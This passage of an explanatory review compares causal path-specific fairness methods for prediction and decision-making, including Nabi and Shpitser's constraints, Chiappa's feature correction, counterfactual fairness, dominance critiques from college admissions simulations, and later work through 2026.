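No policy can change f, and h is the same for both groups. One of their two constraints therefore limits only the difference between groups in g, where the effect of an action depends on S. For instance, a company planning a recruitment campaign cannot change which industries people prefer, but it can avoid methods that work better on one group. The outcome can be divided into these parts in more than one way, so the result depends on how the fitted model divides it. Their other constraint requires that switching from the old policy to the new one benefit both groups equally. In the hotline example, this would rule out visiting everyone, because only group 1 gains.

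Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, raise a different objection, that the 2019 method requires exact knowledge of the causal structure, which people rarely have. Their method avoids this requirement by making decisions statistically independent of S, but it no longer distinguishes between permissible and impermissible paths.

### Correcting a person's features

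DeepMind researchers Chiappa and Gillam (2018) argued in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* that constraining a model's parameters distorts its description of how the data arose, and that averaging discards legitimate information about the individual. They proposed leaving the parameters unconstrained and correcting each person's features when making a prediction.

Suppose men average 60 on a test and women average 50, and a regulator considers this effect of sex unfair. A woman who scores 65 is 15 points above the women's average. The method keeps those 15 points but replaces the 50 with 60, so it predicts her outcome as if she were a man who scored 75. Nabi and Shpitser's method would instead ignore her score.

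The personal component is harder to recover in nonlinear models. Chiappa (2019) estimates it with a neural network in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, a revised version of the earlier paper. If the assumed model is wrong, the estimate can include some of the effect of sex, so Chiappa penalizes differences in its distribution between men and women.

Chiappa compared the methods on the Adult income data, where a model without any correction was 82.7 percent accurate. Nabi and Shpitser's method was 73.8 percent accurate with a fairness constraint too loose to have any effect, and 73.4 percent accurate with their usual constraint. Averaging lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points, and the fairness constraint lowered it by less than half a point. This confirms that averaging caused most of the loss in the 2018 experiment.

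The correction method reached about 78 percent accuracy at a penalty that Chiappa considered fair because the distributions for men and women looked similar. Chiappa judged this by eye and does not report how much of the unfair effect remained. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 73.4 percent, the same as with averaging.

### A single coefficient and a reweighted population

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser responded in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, a paper at the 2022 conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning. They argue that Chiappa's assumptions about hidden variables are often hard to verify, while their own formula for the unfair effect needs only the causal graph. In practice, they still fit models of a chosen form.

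Their first improvement makes the constraint easier to impose. When only the direct effect is unfair, they write the outcome model as

E[Y | s, m, x] = f(s, m, x) − Σₓ,ₘ f(s, m, x) P(m | s', x) P(x) + w₀ + wₛs

where f describes how the outcome varies with the mediators and baseline features. The second term is the average of f over the mediators people would have under s'. Averaging the whole expression in the same way cancels f and leaves w₀ + wₛs, so wₛ is exactly the natural direct effect. An analyst can set it to zero and fit the rest with standard software. This works for any identified set of unfair paths that includes the direct one.

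The second improvement is to train on the records of old and new applicants together, treating the new applicants' outcomes as missing values. This is possible because an employer usually has new applicants' résumés before it needs predictions. The employer must retrain the model whenever someone new applies, and the new applicants must come from the same population as the old ones.

A hybrid method also lets the distribution of X change. Ordinary training gives each of the n records a weight of 1/n, but the hybrid method chooses the weights together with the other parameters, so that the weighted average of the unfair effect is zero. This extra freedom lets the fair world lie closer to the observed one.

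They tested these ideas on 5,000 artificial records with a direct effect of 2.19 and hid a fifth of the outcomes. They measured error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual outcomes.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.999 |
| Nabi and Shpitser's 2018 method | 3.497 |
| Single coefficient | 3.377 |
| Hybrid | 1.166 |
| Hybrid with single coefficient | 1.569 |

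The single-coefficient method barely reduces the error because it still averages. The hybrid methods use all of a person's features and come close to the unconstrained model.

However, *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* measures the remaining direct effect in the fair world, where applicants are weighted differently. Suppose the direct effect is +3 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half, an average of +1. If the first half gets a weight of one quarter and the second half three quarters, the average falls to zero, even though the predictions have not changed and the average among the real applicants is still +1. Some of the hybrid method's accuracy may come from this kind of reweighting.

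The US National Science Foundation helped fund the work through award 1939675. The project's abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, also describes a planned study of heart surgery. African Americans have higher rates of complications and death after surgery, and the team wanted to use electronic health records to estimate how much of the disparity comes from biology, socioeconomic factors and differences in care. Separating these would be difficult because socioeconomic status can affect both a patient's care and health, which makes it a possible recanting witness.

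### A formula for the best fair prediction

Nabi later moved to Emory University and continued this line of work without Shpitser. In *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, Nabi and Benkeser (2024) ask which prediction has the smallest squared error among those with no unfair effect. The paper is an August 2024 preprint, and they do not appear to have published a later version.

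Their answer needs neither a fair world nor averaging over a person's features:

fair prediction = ordinary prediction − Θ × D(z) / σ²

Θ is the unfair effect of the ordinary predictions. D(z) measures how much Θ changes when the prediction changes for people with features z, and σ² is the average of D(z)². If half the people have S = 1 and only the total effect of a randomly assigned S matters, D is 2 for one group and −2 for the other. Each group's predictions then move by half of Θ, in opposite directions. An analyst has to estimate all these quantities, and Nabi and Benkeser provide estimators of Θ that tolerate errors in some of the models.

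The minimum increase in squared error is Θ²/σ², which can be used to check the hybrid method. In the simulation, Θ was 2.19 and the hybrid method raised the error by only 0.167. If its predictions had no direct effect among the simulated people themselves, σ² would have to be at least 29, whereas it is 4 when S is an even coin flip that affects no mediator. The hybrid method's predictions could therefore be fair in the original population only if the two groups differed sharply in their other features.

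The formula makes the largest changes for people whose features are rare in their own group, because those changes reduce Θ most for a given increase in error. In one of Nabi and Benkeser's examples, X is uniformly distributed from −2 to 2, people with higher X are more likely to have S = 1, and S = 1 adds 0.75 to everyone's expected outcome. The formula still gives people with S = 1 predictions 0.22 higher than people with S = 0 at X = 0, and 0.52 lower at either end of the range. The average effect of S on the predictions is zero, but S changes the prediction for almost everyone.

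## Counterfactual fairness, critics and later use, 2017 to 2026

The appeals court asked whether an employer would have treated one particular employee differently. Nabi and Shpitser turned that question into a constraint on an average. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a rival definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) that applies to each individual. Under their definition, a prediction is fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different.

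Let Ŷ be the prediction and Ŷ(s') the prediction the same person would have received with S set to s'. Counterfactual fairness requires

P(Ŷ(s') = y | s, x, m) = P(Ŷ(s) = y | s, x, m)

for every y and s' and for every combination of s, x and m that occurs. The values s, x and m describe the person as he or she actually is. On the left-hand side, S changes and so does everything S affects, including the mediators.

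The simplest way to comply is to predict only from variables that S does not affect. These can include hidden traits that the analyst infers from a causal model. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, although they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer who leaves race out of the data and prices by color alone therefore overcharges them. If the relationships are linear, the insurer can avoid this by using race as well as color, because subtracting the part of the preference due to race leaves the part due to aggression.

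### All paths or chosen paths

Counterfactual fairness constrains the combined influence of the sensitive attribute S along all paths, while Nabi and Shpitser constrain only its influence along paths someone has judged impermissible. At the construction firm, gender affects strength, so hiring on raw strength test results violates counterfactual fairness even if everyone agrees that the work requires strength. Kusner and colleagues grant that variants limited to certain paths are sometimes desirable.

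Adding up the paths can also hide discrimination. The insurer's corrected premiums differ by race for two drivers with identical cars, but this direct effect cancels the effect through the choice of car. That may be acceptable for car insurance, but *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a more troubling case. Women at a startup perform one unit better than they would have as men, and an executive pays men one unit more than women for the same performance. Everyone earns what they would have earned as the other sex, so the salaries are counterfactually fair. The natural direct effect is still one unit, and Nabi and Shpitser's constraint on the direct path would detect it.

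### Each person or the average

Nabi and Shpitser's definition has the opposite weakness, since effects on different people can cancel. This could happen if an employer favors women for office jobs and men for warehouse jobs, and half of the applicants want each kind of job.

| | Hiring rate as men | Hiring rate as women with the same qualifications | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office applicants | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
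| Warehouse applicants | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| All applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Gender shifts every applicant's chance of a job by 20 percentage points, but the average direct effect is zero, so the fair world is identical to the observed one and the method changes nothing.

If the records include the type of job, an analyst can constrain the effect separately for each type. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that effects within groups defined by baseline features are identified in their standard model. Effects on individuals are generally not identified, because nobody observes the same person's mediators under both values of S.

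They illustrate the problem with a second model of the startup. Each person's performance includes a personal component, and in this model being male instead of female reverses its sign. The component is symmetric around zero, so the data look the same as in the first model, but almost everyone would have earned a different salary as the other sex. Counterfactual fairness therefore holds in the first model and fails in the second, and an analyst could not tell which model is right from any amount of salary data. Checking counterfactual fairness requires the model's full equations as well as its graph.

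### A guarantee for individuals and its price

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, tried to protect individuals without knowing those equations. For a yes-or-no decision, let p be the share of people who would get a yes under s', and q the share who would get a yes if S changed to s along the impermissible paths only. They prove that the share of people whose own decision would change is at most

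2 × [ q(1 − p) + p(1 − q) ]

They train a classifier with a penalty that pushes this bound toward zero. Both p and q are population averages of the kind Nabi and Shpitser estimate, so the method needs the causal graph, the usual independence assumptions and a set of paths without a recanting witness. Chiappa's method of correcting each person's features also requires every variable to equal a function of its causes plus a separate personal term. Chikahara and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if, for example, the personal term multiplies the effect of qualifications on the number of children.

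The weaker assumptions make the bound very loose. In the table above, p and q are both 0.5, so the bound is 1, which is uninformative. It would also be 1 for an employer who hired half of all applicants by coin toss, although that rule is as fair to individuals as any can be. The bound reaches zero only when everyone gets a yes or everyone gets a no. Chikahara and colleagues explain their guarantee by this limit, but a classifier that reaches it no longer distinguishes between people.

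Chikahara and colleagues' results on the Adult income data fit this reading. A neural network was 83.2 percent accurate without a constraint, 81.2 percent with Nabi and Shpitser's constraint on the average, and 75.2 percent with the new penalty. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been about as accurate as the network with the new penalty, though Chikahara and colleagues call the loss of accuracy slight.

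### When the two definitions coincide

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, put both definitions into one formula. Let Π be the set of impermissible paths and W some summary of a person's recorded features. A decision rule is path-specifically fair if, for every s',

E[A(s' along Π) | W] = E[A | W]

The left-hand side is the average decision for people with the same W if S changed to s' along the paths in Π. If Π contains every path and W contains every recorded feature, the condition is counterfactual fairness applied to average decisions among people with identical records. Nabi and Shpitser choose the paths in Π and average over the whole population, so their W is the same for everyone.

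The two definitions agree when all paths are impermissible and S has the same effect on everybody, as in a linear model without interactions, because an average effect of zero then means that the effect is zero for each person.

### A college that admits by lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues used this formula to argue that causal fairness can harm the people it is meant to protect. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with a limited number of places. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. Preparation also affects test scores and, together with admission, determines who graduates. The admissions committee sees only race and the test score. It accepts the influence of race through preparation but objects to the path from opportunities directly to the score, because that path may reflect access to test coaching.

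Everyone wants more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged group, but they weigh these goals differently. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another feasible policy is better by everyone's weights. The undominated policies all use a cutoff for each group and admit the applicants with the best prospects in that group. In the simulation, every causally fair policy was strongly dominated by an alternative that produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. When W included all recorded features, the college had to admit every applicant with the same probability under the path-specific rule.

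The proof of this last result starts with the applicant who has the highest chance of admission. The rule requires this chance to equal the average chance among the applicants this person might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so all those possible applicants have the maximum chance too. If any score could have turned into any other, they include everyone in the other group. The chance of everyone else in the first applicant's group must then equal an average over people who have the maximum, so all applicants have the same chance.

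Adding a feature that race does not affect, such as age, would let the college admit students by age alone. The argument fails if a change of race would shift every score by the same amount, because cutoffs that differ by that amount would then satisfy the rule. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such shifts to be uncommon.

(The equations in the admissions example seem to allow slightly more than one lottery. The direct path from race to the decision is permissible there, so the college could give each race different odds. The proof also changes the race that the committee sees, which rules this out.)

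### Do these theorems cover Nabi and Shpitser?

Nilforoshan and colleagues say that the lottery theorem does not apply to Nabi and Shpitser's definition, because the definition does not condition on all the features. They cite a more general theorem to argue that policies under such definitions are still typically dominated. That theorem covers almost every distribution of applicants, but it requires W to take at least two values, each of which can occur in every group. Nabi and Shpitser's W takes only one value, so the general theorem does not cover their definition either.

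The proof depends on this requirement. In outline, fairness at one value of W and the limit on places leave at most one undominated policy that could be fair. The proof then changes the distribution slightly at another value of W so that this policy is no longer fair. This step is impossible if W has only one value.

A policy can satisfy Nabi and Shpitser's constraint without being dominated. Suppose, for example, that only the direct path is impermissible and the test score predicts graduation equally well for both groups. If a college ignores race and admits everyone above one cutoff, race has no direct effect on its decisions. The college also gets as many graduates as its places allow, so no alternative can improve on both goals.

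The exemption is less useful in practice because Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser's 2019 method for learning policies cannot use a new case's S or M. In the admissions example, S is race and M is the test score, so the method has nothing left to distinguish applicants and would have to treat them all alike. The result is the same lottery, even though the theorem does not apply to the definition. If the records also included age, the method could use only age to distinguish applicants.

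Defenders of causal fairness can reply that a fairness constraint should be expected to worsen some other outcomes. An employer who dismisses someone because of race cannot justify it by showing that the firm became more productive. The dominance results are based only on the number of graduates and diversity, so they don't apply to anyone who also cares how the college treats each applicant. This reply is good when the institution bears the loss, but weaker in the admissions example, where the rule also takes places away from the disadvantaged group. Nilforoshan and colleagues would include the desired diversity in the college's objective and choose the policy with the best expected consequences. This still requires causal estimates, but of the effects of admission rather than race.

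### Can race be a cause?

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to ask what would have happened had someone's race been different. Many statisticians accept the slogan "no causation without manipulation," and nobody can assign a person a different race. Nilforoshan and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann on the difficulty of defining such a change. The change could involve only skin color, or also the person's name, family, neighborhood and schooling. The choice affects the results, because anything the analyst counts as part of race can no longer be a mediator, so its influence is counted in the direct effect instead of the indirect one.

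One reply is to study the effect of race as the decision maker perceives it. Researchers can manipulate this perception, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did by changing the names on résumés, or hide a person's appearance. This gives the direct path a clear meaning but doesn't help with paths that begin earlier in life, since a recruiter's perception today cannot change how many children an applicant has or where the applicant went to school. Nabi and Shpitser's constraints on paths through the number of children and marital status therefore need a notion of changing someone's gender that goes beyond changing how others perceive it.

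Even the natural direct effect partly depends on that stronger notion. For people whose S is already s', the mediators keep their actual values, so only the employer's perception has to change. For everyone else, the analyst must also imagine a different history. The reply that appeals to perceived race therefore works best for a direct effect measured within the baseline group.

### Citations and use in 2025 and 2026

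Recent papers often cite Nabi and Shpitser among several sources for the idea of permissible and impermissible paths. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to adopting Nabi and Shpitser's definition in *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference*. They consider banks or courts that cannot pool their records for privacy reasons, and propose testing whether the natural direct effect of S is zero across all of them. The proposal takes up a short passage in a long survey, and they do not test it in an experiment.

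Other papers start from different work. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, credit Chiappa with path-specific fairness, which they describe as an extension of Kusner and colleagues' definition. The commentary *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) cites Kusner and colleagues for counterfactual questions about educational tests and recommends a newer framework for finding the paths that make a test question unfair.

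Kareem and Çeliktaş want lenders to publish a causal graph, with the permissible paths marked, before they use a model. An auditor would then measure the share of applicants whose decision would change if S changed along the impermissible paths. This measure counts people instead of averaging effects, so opposite effects cannot cancel. In simulated data with direct discrimination, the share was 43 percent, but it fell to 1.2 percent when the auditor's graph omitted the direct arrow, so a lender could hide discrimination by publishing a graph without that arrow.

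They also had two experts independently draw the graph and label its arrows, which bears on who should choose the paths. The experts' agreement was 0.81 on which arrows exist and 0.74 on which are admissible, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts on one lending problem are a small sample, and neither represents the applicants.

Learning the graph from data is also risky, because the fairness measure can change with the graph. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared graphs on heart failure records. With a benchmark graph, the direct component of the measure was negative and the indirect and non-causal components were positive. With a graph inferred by an algorithm, the non-causal component was strongly negative and the other two were close to zero. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2025), in *CausalPre*, avoid specifying a graph by adopting a different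 definition of fairness, under which S may influence a decision only through admissible attributes. The user still has to make the moral judgment of which attributes are admissible.

Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that path-based definitions suit categories such as race and gender better than continuous attributes such as age. The definitions compare two values of S at a time, and ages from 20 to 70 in whole years give 1,275 pairs. Edström and colleagues use derivatives instead. If each year of age adds 0.1 prior offenses and each offense adds 2 points to a risk score, the path from age through offenses contributes 0.2 points per year. If a path is impermissible, their criterion requires this product to be zero for every person at every age, which prevents opposite effects on different people from canceling out.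 The method requires smooth relationships between variables and a model of how each variable on the path responds to the one before it.

Plečko and Bareinboim require the prediction to respond to the protected attribute along permissible paths as strongly as the real outcome does. Their framework is much broader than Nabi and Shpitser's. It classifies measures of unfairness by mechanism (direct, indirect or non-causal) and by how finely they divide the population, from everyone down to a single person. Nabi and Shpitser's natural direct effect is the coarsest measure of the direct mechanism. Finer measures detect more discrimination but need stronger assumptions.

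The non-causal category covers associations that S does not produce. In the COMPAS data, for example, race is associated with age and sex, but the cause need not be race or any other recorded variable. Plečko and Bareinboim let users decide whether such associations count as discrimination, and link permissible mechanisms to the legal idea of business necessity. In 2018 US census data on government employees, men earned an average of $14,000 a year more than women. Plečko and Bareinboim estimate that gender had a direct effect of about $10,000 and a further effect of about $5,100 through family status, education and work.

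The tests of these methods use simulated records or existing datasets. Kareem and Çeliktaş had only aggregate figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority and simulated 10,000 loan applicants from them. They leave an audit of a working system to future research. No employer, lender or court used Nabi and Shpitser's method to decide real cases in any of these tests.
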